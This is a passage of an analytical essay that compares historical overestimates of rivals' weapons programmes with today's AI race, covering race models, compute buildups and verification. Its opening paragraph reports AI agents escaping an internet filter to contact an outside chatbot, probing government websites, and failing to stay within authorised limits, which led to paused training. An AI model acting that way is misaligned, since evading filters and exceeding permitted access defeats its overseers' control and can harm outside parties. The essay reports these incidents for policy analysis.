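On 20 September an agent in another OpenAI training run got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, and by 25 September it had said it would pause all other training involving tools for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India linked this wider pause to the chatbot incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed American government websites over the summer. OpenAI also shelved the public release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised limits in tests.

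The pauses were a response to models going beyond what their developers had intended, while the downward revisions of 2025 concerned models that could do less than people had hoped. An incident is also easier to act on than a forecast, because a company can see what its agent did and stop that run.

The pauses had no visible effect on construction. Capex reached a record that quarter, and Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all expected to spend more in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so a short pause in training doesn't cancel the owners' building contracts, and the owners can rent spare chips to other customers. A longer slowdown, like the one Amodei proposed in September, could affect construction. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry adopts some serious "pacing".

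## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table answers the same five questions for each case. Its last column separates established corrections from disputed ones.

| Case | What people estimated | What was true | Who learned, and when | What spending did | Reason for going on | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Germany might be two years ahead | Germany had no serious bomb programme | British intelligence by the end of 1943; Goudsmit in November 1944 | Continued until the bomb was ready, and beyond | Japan, then the post-war world | Established |
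| Bomber and missile gaps | Hundreds of Soviet heavy bombers; up to 500 ICBMs by mid-1961 | About 150 heavy bombers and tankers; 4 ICBMs | Agencies cut the bomber forecast in 1958; McNamara doubted the missile gap by February 1961, the agencies by September | B-52 production ended in 1962; the Minuteman goal rose from 600 to 1,000 | Insurance, then superiority | Established |
| MIRV | The Tallinn system might stop missiles | It was for air defence | The CIA by 1967; all agencies by 1971 | Deployment began in 1970 | A possible upgrade; more Soviet targets | Established |
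| Nuclear-powered aircraft | The Soviet Union was already flying one | A Soviet bomber later carried a reactor that didn't power it | Eisenhower denied the story within days; the agencies revised their own forecasts from 1961 to 1963 | Kennedy cancelled the programme in March 1961 | None, since it stopped | Established, mostly after the cancellation |
| Strategic Computing | Japan would dominate with reasoning computers | Japan built research machines that few companies bought | DARPA's leaders by 1983; the public by 1992 | About $1 billion in ten years, with AI cut from 1987 | Military uses, then faster computers | Established |
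| State race to AGI | China's government is racing to build AGI first | No public sign of a crash programme | Some officials reportedly doubted it in 2017 | Pentagon requests for AI more than doubled from 2021 to 2024 | Spreading American technology; military uses | Disputed |
| Chinese AI capability | China has caught up, or Huawei can replace Nvidia | Tests put open models some months behind; Huawei's output is a small fraction of Nvidia's | Anyone who read the tests and forecasts, from 2025 | American companies kept or raised their plans | Cheaper AI would attract more use | Disputed |
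| Compute buildup | AI would take over coding by 2027 | Not yet known | Forecasters moved the date later in 2025 and earlier in 2026 | Four companies' capex rose from $251 billion in 2024 to $416 billion in 2025, and again in 2026 | Customers wanted more computing power | Disputed, and partly reversed |

None of the five established corrections ended a buildup by itself. Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft before the agencies had corrected much, and B-52 production ended more because of missiles than because of the lower count of Soviet bombers. The disputed cases can't yet count for or against this pattern, because if their estimates were accurate, the continued buildups need no explanation.

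### Why the buildups continued

The low cost of finishing is a better explanation for the atomic bomb project than for the other cases, because the money still to be spent after the Strasbourg finding was small compared with the cost of the war. It doesn't explain the last 400 Minutemen, which the Air Force hadn't ordered when the correction arrived.

Strategic Computing is the best example of a change of rationale, because its stated reason changed from Japan to the Soviet Union and then to fast computers for science. Amazon and Microsoft fit this explanation worst, because they mostly gave the same reason for building data centres before and after the forecasts moved. An alternative reason seems to protect a programme only if it is a good one. Supporters of the nuclear-powered aircraft gave many reasons for it, but other weapons could already do the jobs they proposed.

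Organisations and contractors that depend on a programme are another possible cause. Graham Allison's *Essence of Decision* (1971), a study of the Cuban missile crisis, is the best-known argument for treating government decisions as the result of bargaining among officials whose views depend partly on the organisations they run. Ball's account of the Minuteman force takes the same approach. The MIRV case supports this view best, because the Army and Air Force kept finding reasons to doubt the CIA's reassuring judgement, and each stood to gain a weapon from that doubt.

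In a reply to readers of *Are you really in a race?*, Haydn Belfield also compares Nixon, who ended the American biological weapons programme, with Brezhnev, who enlarged the secret Soviet one. Belfield thinks the Soviet programme had a large military and industrial lobby with a stake in its growth, and that this lobby shaped what leaders thought the country needed. The nuclear-powered aircraft does not fit this explanation well, because Kennedy cancelled it even though the Air Force, the Joint Committee and more than 7,000 contractor employees were behind it.

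Future AI projects could have the same problem. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes that an American government project to build AGI include a body that tracks rivals' progress. The project would need that information, but if it exists because rivals are thought to be close, a tracking body inside it would have much the same incentive as Air Force intelligence had in 1960. An office whose budget doesn't depend on the project would be safer.

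In *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas* (2004), an article on the case for invading Iraq, Chaim Kaufmann suggests several signs that a high threat estimate is more than honest caution. Officials may make claims that disinterested experts find implausible, or hold alarming evidence to a lower standard than reassuring evidence. They may also argue in a circle, citing a rival's supposed weapons as proof of its hostile intentions, and those intentions as proof that it has the weapons.

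By these tests, the 1957 forecast of up to 500 Soviet ICBMs was probably more an error than inflation, because all the agencies shared it. If Cooper's later account is right, his talk of Japan as the arch-enemy was inflation, because he had visited Japan and concluded that it was far behind. Team B came close to circular reasoning when it treated the lack of evidence for a Soviet submarine detector as a sign that the Soviets had hidden one. Kaufmann's signs are harder to look for in claims about a Chinese race to AGI, because experts don't agree on what is plausible.

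Politicians may also expect more blame for building too little than for building too much. The best evidence for this is McNamara's reported fear that Congress would "murder" him over fewer than 950 Minuteman missiles. Yet Kennedy cancelled the nuclear-powered aircraft in the same month he raised the Minuteman goal to 600. Perhaps voters and senators judge a president's whole defence programme, so adding missiles made it politically safer to give up a bomber. If so, fear of blame explains the size of the whole programme better than it explains why any one weapon survived.

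Hedging is a good explanation for the development of MIRV, since satellites might have missed an upgrade of the Tallinn system. It doesn't explain the last few hundred Minuteman missiles well, because the production line had spare capacity, which already gave McNamara a cheaper hedge. Anyone who defends a buildup as insurance should be able to explain why a cheaper hedge wouldn't be enough.

Secrecy delayed the correction of the missile gap estimates, but most of the important secrecy was Soviet. Khrushchev could bluff about his missiles until satellites photographed the places where they would have been deployed. American secrecy explains less, because Joseph Alsop published the new estimate four days after the agencies approved it, and the Minuteman goal still rose. Secrecy explains the Fifth Generation case least, because Japan had published its plans and many people still overestimated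 the project for years.

Secret information can also make an error more persuasive. Ellsberg, quoted by Belfield, later judged that "my clearances had been my undoing", because access to secret estimates had kept him and his colleagues working on an illusory threat.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system set up in 1959 to send urgent intelligence to the president and other top officials. In its first year it cut the delay from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. A similar system for AI could help in an emergency, but slow messages weren't the problem in any of the historical cases. Groves had the British assessment of Germany for months before he would rely on it.

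A rival's response can make an exaggerated estimate come true. The missile gap comes closest to this, since the Soviet Union eventually built more ICBMs than the United States, although it may have planned a large force anyway. The fear of a German bomb is the clearest counterexample. German officials thought nobody would build a bomb during the war, so the American project gave them no reason to start their own.

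A state can also respond to a programme that doesn't exist. The United States disbanded its biological weapons programme, as Nixon had publicly announced in 1969. Belfield describes how the Soviet Union still assumed that the United States would cheat on the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Partly for that reason, the Soviet Union itself cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history.

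### Two models of what rivals know

Accurate information about a rival could make a race more dangerous in some circumstances, even though these cases seem to show that every government should want it.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a model in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level; otherwise it causes a disaster.

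A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it given what the others choose (a Nash equilibrium).

Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or the other's. If both choose safety level s, each wins half the time. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth se. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain, εse/μ, equals the loss, ε/2, when s = μ/(2e), with s capped at 1.

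If each team knows only its own capability, a strong team can be careful, while a weak one has more reason to take risks. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader's choice of safety level depends on the size of its lead. Suppose e is 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If it chose a safety level above 0.2, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety and still have some chance of success. The leader therefore chooses 0.2, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. With a lead of 1 or more, it could be completely safe.

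For two teams, the formulas give these average chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum capability (μ) | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Differences in skill can outweigh anything a team gains by cutting corners when μ is 2, but cutting corners matters more when μ is 0.5. In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rival's. Learning the rival's capability as well as their own makes teams safer than knowing only their own in just the third row, where both enmity and the importance of skill are low.

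When skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, the danger arises when both teams are weak, because a weak team can win only then. If both teams' skill is public, the danger arises whenever the two are close, even if both are strong. Two teams are more often close than both weak, so making their skill public can raise the average risk.

This result depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add luck to a similar model with two states. If the states' scores are k₁ and k₂, the first state wins with probability e<sup>mk₁</sup> / (e<sup>mk₁</sup> + e<sup>mk₂</sup>), where e is now the mathematical constant of about 2.72. The number m, which they call decisiveness, determines how much a small advantage matters. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins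 52 percent of the time if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 99 percent if m is 50.

In the model's main example, public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when m is above that. If luck matters a lot, a state gains little by cutting corners, and states that can see each other's capabilities respond more strongly to this than states that have to guess. Private knowledge is never safer than complete ignorance in the model.

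Better information therefore lowers risk when it shows that one rival is far ahead, because the leader can be careful without losing its lead and the other side has little to gain from taking risks. It raises risk when it shows that the rivals are close and a small lead is likely to decide the race. By this logic, accurate reports that Huawei makes few chips should calm American officials, while accurate reports of a strong new Chinese model should alarm them.

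Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. AI that improves mainly because companies use more chips would then create a more dangerous race than AI that depends on an unpredictable new idea. The belief that the first country with AGI will dominate permanently also adds to the danger, because it makes a rival's success look worse.

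They also consider what happens if the loser's tests can cause a disaster too, as they could in AI. If both states contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is at its maximum and neither state knows its own or its rival's capabilities, the safety level each chooses can fall to half of what it would be if only the winner's choice mattered. Each state's caution lowers its own chance of winning, but both share the safety benefit.

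Some historical examples fit the model. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons and did not set off an arms race with its rivals. The Soviet Union launched its first satellite openly, and the United States, which had underestimated Soviet progress, hurried its own into orbit within four months.

The missile gap fits the model less well. Emery-Xu and colleagues say that the United States built ICBMs quickly because it wrongly thought it was behind. That explains the buildup in the late 1950s. But the planned Minuteman force still grew after October 1961, when both governments knew that the United States was well ahead. The model may not apply to that decision, because it is about taking risks with a new technology and the extra Minutemen were more copies of an existing missile.

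Both models also treat a competitor as a single decision-maker. They leave out domestic pressures, such as an Air Force that wants more missiles or a senator who might punish restraint, so they can't explain why a government would ignore good news about a rival. They also don't include a rival that has decided not to compete, as Germany had by mid-1942, and the nearest equivalent is a very weak rival.

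### How corrections became believable

In the models, what states learn about each other is true, but real rivals can bluff. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that Khrushchev exaggerated his missile force, hoping the United States would give up because it thought it was too far behind. He offered no proof, and the Americans sped up instead.

In the historical cases, the most convincing evidence was hard to fake. The Germans had written the Strasbourg papers for their own use. Satellites photographed Soviet launch sites repeatedly and covered enough of the country that the absence of sites in an area was also evidence. Analysts could still misread a good picture, as CIA analysts did when a shadow hid the wings of a Soviet missile.

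The Soviet Union didn't believe Nixon's voluntary announcement that the United States was giving up biological weapons. Such an announcement was much less convincing than a count of missile sites, and no equivalent count was possible for biological weapons because a laboratory can be small and can have a peaceful purpose.

AI software shares some of these problems. In "The AI that Wasn't There", an essay in Perry World House's *Policy Roundtable* (2020), Missy Cummings warns about faked advances. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists quotes her as saying that "the perception of AI prowess may be just as important as having such capabilities". Countries that tried and failed to copy a faked advance might take their failure as a sign that the rival was further ahead.

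Her argument seems strongest for military AI, which outsiders can't download and test. When China paraded drones designed to fly beside fighter jets in 2025, spectators could see the aircraft but not how well the software would fly them in a battle. The Soviets deceived observers about how many bombers they had at their 1955 air display. Photographs of airfields eventually corrected that count, but photographs can't show how a drone's software will behave when an enemy jams its radio.

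Counting chips is one way to estimate the size of an AI buildup, as photographing missiles was for an arms buildup. It is useful because advanced chips come from few factories and large AI projects need many of them. But in IFP's smuggling scenario for 2026, an analyst who counted only Chinese production would miss 62 percent of the new supply. A count also doesn't show whether the owners are using the chips to train a powerful model or to answer customers' questions.

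Electricity use can reveal large data centres that their owners would like to hide. If each advanced chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a site that draws 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 chips. If the chips are much less efficient than the analyst assumes, the site has far less computing power, so electricity use is better for setting an upper limit on computing power than for estimating it.

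Analysts who watch for sudden increases in electricity use can easily miss small projects. At 1.4 kilowatts each, the 2,048 chips that DeepSeek used to train V3 would have drawn about 3 megawatts, less than a thousandth of the capacity that Amazon's cloud business added in 2025. Analysts using this method would probably have missed the training run that later alarmed investors. They would be better at detecting the kind of state programme that people fear, if such a programme really needed hundreds of thousands of chips in a few places.

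Independent tests measure capability most directly. When a company releases a model's weights, a foreign laboratory can run the model on questions that the developer has never seen, which makes a false claim hard to sustain. However, such tests establish only the minimum that a country can do. They can't rule out a better model in private use, and unlike with Soviet missiles, there is no list of places to search for one. Testers can also underestimate a model if they don't know how to get the best performance from it.

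The three methods would support one another in some cases. For example, a country with few chips and little unexplained electricity use is less likely to have a very strong unreleased model. But none of the methods can establish what a government intends to do next year. Belfield suggests also watching whether leading researchers stop publishing and whether government spending changes, which might reveal a decision earlier. Researchers sometimes stop publishing for commercial reasons, so a drop in publications would be weak evidence on its own.

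Researchers disagree about whether this is enough to verify an agreement. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are optimistic about verifying an agreement on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every mental task. They argue that a race to build it would carry such risks of war, loss of control and extreme concentration of power that rational states would prefer mutual restraint. They call this a trust dilemma because each state would hold back if it could be sure that the other was holding back too, and verification could provide that assurance.

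Katzke and Futerman expect verification to work because a superintelligence project would look very different from civilian AI and would not be part of the ordinary economy. That might be true of a secret government site, but companies now develop AI on the same kinds of chips that their paying customers use, and often rent from the same landlords. The papers collected by Perry World House and RAND are more doubtful. Collectively, they describe traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" to distinguish military uses from civilian ones.

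Hastings-Woodhouse recommends research into controls built into chips, so that inspectors could check how owners use them. These controls could partly solve the problem of telling civilian work from a forbidden project. They would do little about chips already sold without them, or about chips that a rival makes for itself.

### The objection that the cases were hand-picked

A reader of Belfield's essay objected that its two main stories were both about exaggerated threats, and that it only briefly mentioned cases that pointed the other way. Belfield agreed that the essay would be "quite clearly" inadequate if it claimed to show an overall pattern, because it didn't define the full set of cases and could be accused of choosing them by their outcome. He said he had meant to offer a cautionary tale that would make people stop and check whether they were really in a race.

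A comparison built on famous false alarms, like the table above, can't show how often governments overestimate their rivals. It may also exaggerate how often a buildup continues after the estimate behind it is corrected, because a programme that stops early leaves little for historians to study.

Suppose exaggerated estimates set off 20 buildups, and 15 of them stopped soon after a correction. If historians remember all five that continued but only three that stopped, they will find that five of eight (63 percent) continued, when the true figure is 5 of 20 (25 percent). The cases can still show how a buildup survives a correction, since that requires only good evidence about each one.

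There is plenty of evidence of underestimated threats. Belfield mentions an American forecast that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it tested one four years after the war. Wohlstetter pointed out that later American forecasts of Soviet missiles were also too low. Belfield cites the British programme to build the battleship Dreadnought in the early 1900s as a possible case of accurate intelligence. He and his co-author also write in the Bulletin that not every sprint for a new weapon is a mistake, and that not every mistaken one is dangerous.

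The hindsight objection that readers raised about the atomic bomb also applies to the other cases, because a decision can be good even if the estimate behind it turns out to be wrong. The objection is much weaker for decisions that officials made after the estimate was corrected.

The underestimates also suggest that governments respond faster to bad news than to good. The United States launched its first satellite four months after the Soviet Union did. Soon after the first Soviet atomic test in 1949, American officials decided to pursue the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, against the advice of Oppenheimer, Conant and Fermi. But the planned Minuteman force was still growing two years after the government learned how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

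A cautious government might reasonably behave this way if being unprepared is much worse than having too many weapons. The bad news in these examples was unusually public, and there are too few episodes to distinguish caution from politics. A better study would list all the threat estimates of a period before checking which were right, then compare each later budget with the plan from before the correction. Belfield has said he would like someone to find out whether overestimates or underestimates are more common, perhaps starting with the United States during and after the Second World War.
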